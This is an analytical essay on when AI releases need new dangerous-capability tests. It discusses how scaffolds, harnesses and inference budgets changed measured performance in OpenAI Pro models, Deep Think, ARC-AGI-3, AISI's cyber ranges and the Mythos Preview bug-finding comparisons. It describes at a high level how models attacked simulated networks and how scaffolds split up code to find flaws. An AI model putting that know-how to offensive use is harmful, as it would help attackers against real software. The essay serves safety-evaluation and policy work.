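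Mahajan and the co-author thought that GPT-5.4 Pro was very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, partly because OpenAI's filters still applied to it. They said OpenAI might have tested it internally, but they were willing to bet that it hadn't run a full set of tests. The public record doesn't show whether it did, and missing results don't show that OpenAI broke its policy. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post after readers pointed out that Pro was probably a scaffold around the same model, but they still recommended that an independent team test such releases.

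OpenAI published more about GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. It again treated the ordinary model's results as strong proxies for Pro's, and tested Pro separately where it thought the Pro setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Pro did noticeably better on a biochemistry test, scoring 39%, compared with 32% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. On questions about hands-on biological knowledge, Pro narrowly passed the expert consensus score of 80%, while the ordinary version fell short once OpenAI excluded refusals.

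In cybersecurity, OpenAI ran Pro on one benchmark, where both versions did slightly better than earlier models. It skipped a set of hacking puzzles because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale. It doesn't report Pro's results on simulated networks, but the ordinary version had already passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, leaving only one for Pro to add. In a more important test, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 try to break into widely used, well-defended software, using a large compute budget and a scaffold that could keep many lines of investigation going for days. That budget may well exceed what a customer gets from one request to Pro, although OpenAI doesn't compare the two. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, thought testing Pro only where it mattered was fine in most cases.

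### Google's Deep Think

Google DeepMind did a separate, full assessment of the first public version of Deep Think, which lets a Gemini model pursue several hypotheses in parallel. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) attributes the decision to "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models the company had already tested. Like ChatGPT agent, this version had extra training, so thinking time wasn't the only change.

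The assessment's new finding was that Deep Think had reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold (an early mark that provides a safety buffer) for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold itself, so it added safeguards before release. Multiple-choice scores had gone up, but the decision was based mainly on general capability and the judgement of fifteen experts. They worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches with some steps.

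The testers used a preliminary version of Deep Think, with a slightly different prompt and different settings for long answers. Google DeepMind didn't think these differences mattered. It may be right, but they were in the scaffold and inference settings, which also accounted for much of the difference between Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google released a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think on 12 February 2026 (*Gemini 3 Deep Think*, 2026) without publishing safety results. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked whether he had missed the system card, because it seemed "nuts" to him to skip one after such a jump in capability. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's position was that the increase hadn't triggered any requirement under its safety framework, but that it had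 run extra tests and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz was glad of the tests but called it unacceptable to delay sharing them and to claim they weren't required.

Google DeepMind published the results a week later in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which its *Model cards* page dates to 19 February. The company had tested the new model mainly in Deep Think mode. The model remained below the alert thresholds in every area except cybersecurity, where earlier models had already passed the threshold. For cybersecurity, Google DeepMind tested the model with and without Deep Think. The model did considerably worse with Deep Think once the testers accounted for its cost, and it didn't look more capable even with a large budget. Extra thinking time therefore doesn't raise every dangerous ability, but Google DeepMind had to run the comparison to find this out.

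Mowshowitz also reports that the February upgrade ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the weights had changed as well as the scaffold, and customers had used a new model under the old one's name for a week. Before this came out, critics and defenders had treated the upgrade as a better scaffold and argued about whether it needed its own tests.

### Whether users could build the same thing

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics of Google's release were focused on the wrong issue. He argued that anyone willing to write a scaffold and spend more on inference could already get far more capability than Deep Think offered. Developers wrote most of their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra inference compute made so much difference. Brown proposed measuring what a model can do with, for example, $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold. He thought that if developers did this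 for every model, releasing a mode like Deep Think would do little more than give casual users easier access to a good scaffold.

That exception is important in biology, where OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, who may gain a lot from a ready-made scaffold.

Mowshowitz argued that if users could already build a scaffold as good as Google's, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one when it first released the model, and other companies should do the same. If Google's scaffold was appreciably better, he argued, that scaffold needed its own tests. He added that much of the difficulty of using more inference compute is working out how to use it well, so a product that does this automatically gives a malicious user something new.

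It is unclear whether a laboratory can keep its best scaffold private. Users normally choose their own scaffolds, and it would be hard to define which ones a laboratory should prohibit. But a laboratory can train a model to work with a particular scaffold and offer the two together only through its own website. It can also use rate limits and monitoring to make some outside scaffolds impractical.

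AI companies mostly let users choose the scaffold for coding. Anthropic sells Claude Code, OpenAI sells Codex and Google has Antigravity, but all three also sell access to their models through an API, which lets other software use them. Google DeepMind, for example, distributes Gemini 3.1 Pro through both Antigravity and its API, and requires no particular software. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, works with models from many companies, and anyone can read or rewrite its scaffold. A developer that tested a model only in its own coding agent would therefore miss setups that users can easily reach. The official products still have a price advantage. Aldo Cortesi, a programmer whom Mowshowitz quotes, considered using Gemini through the API with a different scaffold but thought the leading companies' pricing steered people strongly toward subscriptions.

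Pro versions are harder to copy. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 Pro through its API but runs the parallel work on its own servers, so customers can use the scaffold without seeing it. A commenter on Mahajan's post suggested that users could get fairly close by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. Users couldn't reproduce OpenAI's method exactly, because the API hides the full reasoning behind each answer. Comparing a homemade version with Pro would show how much of Pro's advantage users can't reproduce. If the two did about equally well, Brown would be right that OpenAI should have covered the gain when it tested the ordinary model.

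### What should lead to a new assessment

There are several plausible rules for when to retest a product. The table applies three of them to the releases above, based on what the developers and their critics have published.

| Release | Did the weights change? | Was there a large gain? | Was the previous model already near a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | No | Not established | Yes, in biology |
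| ChatGPT agent | Yes | No, a small one in biology | Yes, in biology |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Yes | Yes | Past the alert in cybersecurity only |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Apparently not | Yes, on biology research tasks | Not established |
| Deep Think upgrade, February 2026 | Reportedly | Yes | Past the alert in cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | No | Seven points above GPT-5.5 in biochemistry | Not established |

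A rule based on new weights would miss the Pro versions. Outsiders also couldn't have applied it to the February upgrade, because they didn't know which model they were using. A rule based on new product names would do no better, because a company can turn a separate product into an ordinary setting. *Gemini update adds a new reasoning tier* reports, for example, that the highest thinking setting of Gemini 3.1 Pro behaves like a lightweight Deep Think.

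Google DeepMind said in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* that it intended to evaluate any of its most powerful models that could show an exceptional increase in capabilities. This rule worked well for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but it could miss the gradual progress that worried OpenAI in biology. OpenAI's own biochemistry test has the same weakness. The company decided in advance to investigate if the score rose by 30 points from one model to the next, so four successive rises of eight points would add up to 32 without prompting an investigation.

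Retesting whenever the previous model was near a threshold would have covered o3-pro and ChatGPT agent. But it might not have led Google DeepMind to test whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could help with weapons, since the earlier models hadn't reached the alert level for that risk.

A better rule would combine the previous two and count gains from the last full assessment. Before releasing a product, the developer would run a small sample of its dangerous-capability tests with the product's own tools and full thinking time. It would repeat the full set if the total gain since the last full assessment exceeded, say, half the distance from that assessment's score to the threshold. Suppose a model scored 30 in its last full assessment and the threshold is 50. A new mode that adds 8 points wouldn't require a full assessment, but a later tool that adds another 5 would, because the total gain of 13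 exceeds 10, half the distance to the threshold.

The developer could skip the sample if it had already tested the model with at least as much compute and equally good tools, as Brown recommends and as OpenAI may have done for GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. It would have to show that the earlier setting was as strong, because spending a large budget on many short attempts isn't the same as spending it on a few long ones.

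The main objection to testing Pro versions is that they are expensive to run. Mahajan's accidental $6,000 bill gives some idea of the cost. That is a lot for a small research group to spend on one set of biology tasks, but very little for OpenAI. For o3-pro, a sample of the biology tests would have been enough to show whether thinking longer had used up the small margin o3 had left below the threshold.

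## How much the scaffold changes a model's measured capability

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of reasoning tests, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, with no retraining in between. Most of the product comparisons above change the weights as well as the scaffold, so this is a much cleaner measurement of what a scaffold can add.

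### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to try actions to learn what each one does, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to get there. A language model receives each frame as text. The score depends on finishing levels and on how few actions the player takes compared with the people ARC Prize tested. People can solve all the games, but the efficiency measure is strict. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

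A game can run to hundreds of frames, so a model that forgets what it has learned is at a serious disadvantage. The two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses, differ mainly in what they let the model remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, so Astra invented a compact shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. Neither feature has any knowledge of the puzzles built in.

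ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
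| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, so the 37.2-point gap between them isn't purely the effect of the harness. At equal effort, the gap is at least 35.9 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Every run with the adapter also cost less than every run with the Standard harness, so a user wouldn't have to pay extra for the additional capability.

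OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and was arguing for its own settings, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the finding.

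ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so most of the apparent progress did come from the new model.

A release gate should use the score measured with retained reasoning and compaction, because OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex and offers them to programmers through its API. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability, a developer that tested Astra with the Standard harness would have tested a weaker version of the product than almost all users can get.

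ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra wrote programs that read the board, simulated the game and searched for a solution, and for longer games it built small software libraries. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding its way, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. A model with a terminal can thus write part of its own scaffold, which makes the two harder to separate. A test that leaves out the terminal also leaves out everything the model would have built with it.

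Other scaffolds may raise other models' scores as much. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, against an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the difference between the scores measures the harness's effect only if both runs used the same games under the same rules. ARC Prize makes 25 games public, so anyone can tune a harness on them.

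The puzzle results show that a model can look much weaker than it is when its scaffold discards information from earlier steps. Long cyber operations also require a record of what the model has already tried, so a test with the same flaw could underestimate its ability there. The results don't show that Astra is dangerous, because the puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, and solving them doesn't help anyone attack a network or grow a virus.

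### Larger budgets on cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how models' hacking performance changes with more inference compute. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the study, which AISI published in March 2026 with Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations. Each organisation ran models on its own private tasks with much larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

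A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI gave its agents a compaction tool to keep track of such long attempts. The results therefore reflect both the budget and the scaffold. Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

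AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. If S(b) is the success rate with budget b, and β is the gain per doubling, then

S(b) = S(b₀) + β log₂(b / b₀).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so β, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, another ten points would take almost two more doublings, to about 180 million tokens. The trend can't continue past 100%, but it explains why a modest budget can produce a reassuringly low score.

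Even at AISI's limit, an attempt cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing costs much more in total because testers have to repeat many tasks many times to get a reliable success rate, while an attacker may need only one success. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes to help judge how far to raise the budget. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time at $1 per attempt, 30% at $10 and 35% at $50. The average cost per success is then $50, $33 and $143 respectively. An attacker who can retry freely would choose the $10 budget, and a tester who stopped at $1 would badly underestimate what that attacker could do.

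AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But it used the same type of scaffold for the models it compared, and the newer ones gained more from the larger budgets. The scaffold may make a long attempt possible, but the model still has to be capable enough to make use of it.

AISI found the same pattern on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, and AISI saw no plateau.

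AISI later added results for Claude Mythos Preview on the company network, which is called The Last Ones. The model averaged 22 of the 32 steps and completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps. Performance was still rising when AISI stopped at 100 million tokens.

AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, explains why small token budgets are especially misleading on hard tasks. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, agents needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that would take a skilled person ten times as long. Work that takes a person an hour took an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work would take billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million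 tokens. OpenAI's higher cyber thresholds describe long, complicated attacks, so a small budget hides the results most relevant to the gate.

### The hardened range of December 2026

The Last Ones was weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a way through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder range with stronger security and no planted route. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing and building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

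| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

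Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. The 50-million-token limit from AISI's March study would have stopped a typical run before it succeeded. AISI might then have reported that the model usually failed, even though the same model succeeded every time when it was allowed more tokens.

AISI had several reasons to be cautious about what the test showed:

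- It switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public can get from them.
- The network had automatic protection but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the clutter of old systems that most companies have.
- Its software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation.
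- A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

The setup mistake probably matters most. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models in effect started from "a position of assumped compromise". The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once partly inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The National Cyber Security Centre also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

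In other ways, the test may understate what the models can do. Help Net Security reports that AISI said better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as believing that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it had published. The Astra models couldn't score any higher on this range because they won every completed run, but a better scaffold could make their attacks faster and cheaper, or help them with a harder network.

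Sol might succeed with a better scaffold. Replacing Sol with Astra turned consistent failure into consistent success, which is strong evidence that the model matters a great deal. But a run of failures with one setup doesn't show that Sol would fail with every other. Even with the same setup, a system that succeeds in one attempt out of five will fail twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. To find out how far a better scaffold could narrow the gap with Astra, AISI would have to test Sol on the same range with several good scaffolds and larger budgets.

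### Putting the gains on a common scale

A gain of 25 points on one test may be harder to achieve than a gain of 40 on another. In their 2023 review, Davidson and colleagues therefore expressed each gain as a multiple of the model's training compute, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. They used this measure to compare tools, prompts, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers.

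Suppose that, on some test, ten times as much training compute adds 10 points, and a new scaffold adds 7 points to an existing model. To gain 7 points through training instead, the developer would need about five times the original compute (10^(7/10) ≈ 5), so the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is about five.

The measure suits a policy that uses training compute to decide which models need testing. If a rule requires a new test whenever training compute grows fourfold, a scaffold that improves a model as much as a fivefold increase would not trigger it. But the conversion depends on knowing how scores on the particular test rise with training compute, and it becomes unreliable when the scaffold takes a model beyond anything that developers have trained. Astra with the Provider Adapter also scored 99.9%, which leaves almost no room to measure what a larger model would have added.

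AISI's July study allows gains to be converted into months of progress instead. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, so the larger budget was worth roughly 13 months of progress at that rate. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget could believe a capability was more than a year away when its users could already reach it by using more tokens.

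The benefit also seems to be growing. AISI found that the upward trend in the best models' horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If that continues, a safety margin large enough for one generation of models would be too small for the next, even if testers kept the same methods.

### Where more compute or scaffolding adds little

Extra compute barely improves results on some tasks. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model AISI tested reached a plateau within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing whether an exploit works. When the agent gets no clear feedback, it may use the extra compute to repeat the same mistake or polish a wrong answer.

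This suggests that gains on cyber tasks may not carry over to biological weapons. A faulty program crashes at once, but a faulty laboratory procedure might not fail for days, and someone has to report the failure to the model. Parts of biology can still benefit, as GPT-5.5 Pro's seven-point gain in biochemistry shows. Developers should therefore expect a scaffold to affect planning, literature searches and work with biological software differently from practical laboratory work.

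Even in fields with good feedback, the results vary. AISI notes that METR's results suggest extra tokens may not keep helping on all software tasks. Deep Think showed no gain in cybersecurity, but this is consistent with AISI's results, because AISI gave its agents longer attempts to act and recover from mistakes rather than more ideas to pursue in parallel.

In Astra's own results with the Provider Adapter, maximum reasoning effort added only 1.9 points over no reasoning effort, partly because the score was already near 100%. With the Standard harness, maximum effort added 27.5 points, but low effort did worse than none. A tester who studied only one harness would misjudge how much reasoning effort helps with the other.

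AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set, which an average can hide. A developer that clears a new model mainly because it looks similar to the old one overall may miss a dangerous task on which the new model has improved sharply.

### How large a safety margin would have to be

Developers' safety buffers are meant to cover gaps like these. We can see how large a buffer might have to be by imagining that ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability and that a developer set the threshold at 80%.

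The developer tests Astra at maximum effort with the Standard harness, gets 62.7% and concludes that the model is 17.3 points below the 80% threshold. Users then turn on retained reasoning and compaction, choose high effort and reach 99.9%, a gain of 37.2 points. A margin of 20 points would have stopped Astra, because it would have put the pass mark at 60%, 2.7 points below Astra's score. But a model that scored 55% would still have passed, and the same gain would have taken it to 92.2%. To stop every model that such a gain would take to the threshold, the developer would need a margin of at least 37.2 points, and so a pass mark no higher than 42.8%.

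The margin also depends on the effort level in the test. If the developer had tested Astra at low effort, the score would have been 17.5%, which is 82.4 points below the best score users could reach. The necessary margin would then be larger than the threshold, so even a score of zero wouldn't pass, and the developer would have to run a better test.

This arithmetic assumes that the better harness adds the same number of points to every model's score. It might instead multiply the score, or multiply the odds (the score divided by 100% minus the score). The table applies each rule to Astra's improvement at maximum effort, from 62.7% to 98.6%. The last column shows what Sol, starting from 13.3%, would have scored with OpenAI's better settings under each rule.

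| Assumed effect of the better harness | Highest safe test score for a threshold of 80% | Prediction for Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 35.9 points | 44% | 49% |
| Multiplies the score by 1.57 | 51% | 21% |
| Multiplies the odds by 42 | 9% | 87% |

Sol reached 38.3%. Adding points would have overestimated its improvement, multiplying the odds would have overestimated it enormously, and multiplying the score would have underestimated it. An overestimate could lead a developer to hold back a safe model, and an underestimate could lead it to release a dangerous one. The comparison is rough, because Sol played the public games with OpenAI's own version of the harness, while Astra played a separate set of games that ARC Prize doesn't fully publish. Still, none of the three rules carries over well from one OpenAI model to another on the same benchmark.

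There is even less reason to expect the gap to carry over to a different kind of task. Much of Astra's gain came from no longer losing its reasoning between moves. AISI's cyber agents already had a compaction tool, so adding one to their scaffold couldn't produce the same gain. They might gain more from a debugger or a better way of dividing the work, neither of which would help in a puzzle game. A better scaffold might add almost nothing on the healthcare tasks. A percentage on a proxy test also has no fixed relation to the harm a model could do, so a 37-point difference may represent a large increase in danger on one test and a trivial one on another.

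A developer can calculate a margin more reliably for inference compute, because it can measure how performance changes with the number of tokens used. In AISI's illustration, each doubling of the token budget adds about 5.4 points. If the developer tests with 50 million tokens and expects serious attackers to use up to 400 million, it should allow for three more doublings, or about 16 points. It would also have to revise its forecast of attackers' token use as tokens get cheaper.

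No such curve exists for scaffolds, because nobody can order them in advance from worst to best. The developer can test several good ones and see how much the scores differ, but the next scaffold may work in a way none of them did. Testing with the best available scaffold at least removes the part of the gap that is already known. With Astra, that would have meant turning on two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products.

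## Claude Mythos Preview and the claim that weaker models with scaffolds can do the same

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. The Decoder reported that about 50 organisations had access.

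Within two days, AISLE, a security company, published tests in which small, cheap models recognised some of the same flaws. AISLE concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model. If so, Anthropic restricted the wrong thing, because anyone can build a scaffold and many capable models are free to download.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, the company assessed the model for four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of those kinds, misaligned models, and the automation of research. Cyberattacks were not among them, and the company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

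The decision therefore came from a separate judgement, not from a capability threshold. Anthropic judged that the skills that made the model useful to defenders would also help attackers if everyone had it. This meant the company didn't have to decide whether the ability belonged to the model or to its tools, and could look at what the model did with a scaffold, a debugger and a large budget. But it never specified what evidence would lead it to lift the restriction, so an outsider can't tell whether proof that a free model could do the same work would have changed its mind.

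Most of the evidence came from real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a working exploit the next morning.

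Anthropic worried more about the exploits than the flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The test was easier than attacking a real browser because it left out Firefox's sandbox and some other defences. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models after Anthropic removed those flaws.

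Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automatic bug-finding tools did. They worry that attackers could gain more before then if developers release such models carelessly. The restriction was meant to let defenders secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

Outside testers found that Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete an attack on a simulated industrial system or find a new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI thought the model was stronger than earlier ones but couldn't reliably attack hardened networks.

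Dividing the work into four jobs helps show whether a weaker model with a good scaffold can match Claude Mythos Preview. The jobs are searching a large program for places worth examining, detecting a flaw in a given piece of code, checking whether a reported flaw is real, and building an exploit.

### Detecting a flaw in the right piece of code

AISLE first tested whether models could detect flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the function (a short, named section of a program) that contained each flaw, explained the context and asked whether the code had security problems. Each model got a single request and no tools. Fort is AISLE's founder and chief scientist, and AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, so the company benefits if customers think the system matters more than the model. But he published the transcripts and acknowledged the tests' limits.

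All eight models found a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that Anthropic had presented as one of its main results. The flaw is a common mistake in which a program copies data without checking that it fits. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw is harder to see because it depends on several conditions holding at once. Fort's prompt for it included a hint about the arithmetic, but only one of the eight models, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the full explanation. Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw well, described the OpenBSD code as robust.

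Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a similar test without the hints. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran five public models eight times each. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the kind of flaw every time when given only the FreeBSD function. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 identified all three parts of the flaw once and two parts in the other seven runs, while Gemini missed it every time. DeepSeek R1 described the flaw correctly in one run and then concluded that the code was safe.

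Almost any recent model, then, can detect common mistakes, but subtle ones require a stronger model or a good hint. Fort could give a good hint because he already knew the answer. A scaffold can suggest general things to look for, but it has to try many of these on every function, and each one adds cost and another chance of a false alarm.

### Searching a whole program

Anthropic used a scaffold too, though a simple one. Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's coding agent in an isolated container with the program and gave it a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Many copies then worked in parallel, each on a different file, and could run the program to test their guesses. Another copy reviewed the reports and discarded the trivial ones.

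Fort points out that Anthropic's scaffold closely resembles what AISLE and others had already built, which supports his view that the scaffold is necessary. But Anthropic had used the same scaffold with weaker models in earlier exercises, so the scaffold doesn't explain why the results improved so much. The new model is the more likely cause, along with any increase in the number of runs.

Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs over OpenBSD. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. When Semgrep gave its five public models the whole file instead of a single function, none of them fully identified either flaw. But a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time. Semgrep's test shows that these models didn't find the flaws reliably with a simple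 prompt, but a search with hundreds of runs might still have found them.

Vidoc Security, which also sells a security product, got much better results from two of the same models. According to its report, *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, it used the open-source coding agent OpenCode. The model first planned how to divide a file into sections. A separate agent then examined each section and could read other files to check suspected vulnerabilities. The table compares Opus 4.6's results in Semgrep's two tests with those in Vidoc's.

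| What Opus 4.6 received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file and a general request (Semgrep) | Right function in 7 of 8 runs, but never as its first answer | Missed in 8 of 8 runs |
| Only the flawed function (Semgrep) | Right function and kind of flaw in 8 of 8 runs | All three parts in 1 of 8 runs, two parts in the others |
| The whole file, which the model divided into sections (Vidoc) | Same flaw in 3 of 3 runs | Same flaw in 3 of 3 runs |

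The comparison isn't exact, because Vidoc accepted any answer with an equivalent root cause, while Semgrep looked for particular parts of the explanation. Still, the weights were the same, and the model went from missing the OpenBSD flaw every time to finding it every time. Dividing up the file probably accounts for much of the difference.

The results still depended on the model. With Vidoc's scaffold, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs and the OpenBSD flaw in none. Both models found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, but got only partial results on two other flaws Anthropic had described, in FFmpeg and wolfSSL. The best attempt on wolfSSL correctly reported that the code skipped a security check, but was wrong about which check and why it mattered.

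In both companies' tests, a person had chosen the file. AISLE's next experiment, described in Fort's *System Over Model*, instead used a scanner that reads every file in a program, usually with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest current model at the time. The model writes a short briefing on each file, looks for flaws using the briefing as context, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times. It can search the rest of the program for text but can't run anything.

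AISLE ran the scanner on the FreeBSD kernel (the core of the operating system), which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. In ten hours, it produced hundreds of findings that passed its own review. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the FreeBSD security team began investigating another that had apparently been in the code for about 26 years. All of AISLE's computing that weekend cost under $100.

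This is good evidence that scaffolding and cheap computation can take over much of the search. A weak model doesn't need to guess where to look if scanning all the code is cheap enough, but it can only find flaws it can recognise. AISLE's main system had earlier found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the simple scanner reliably found only a handful of them. Fort also doesn't claim that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. The scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in most runs on the file that contained it, but Fort doesn't report where it would have ranked among the hundreds of findings from a full scan, and his reviewers would have stopped long before the two-hundredth.

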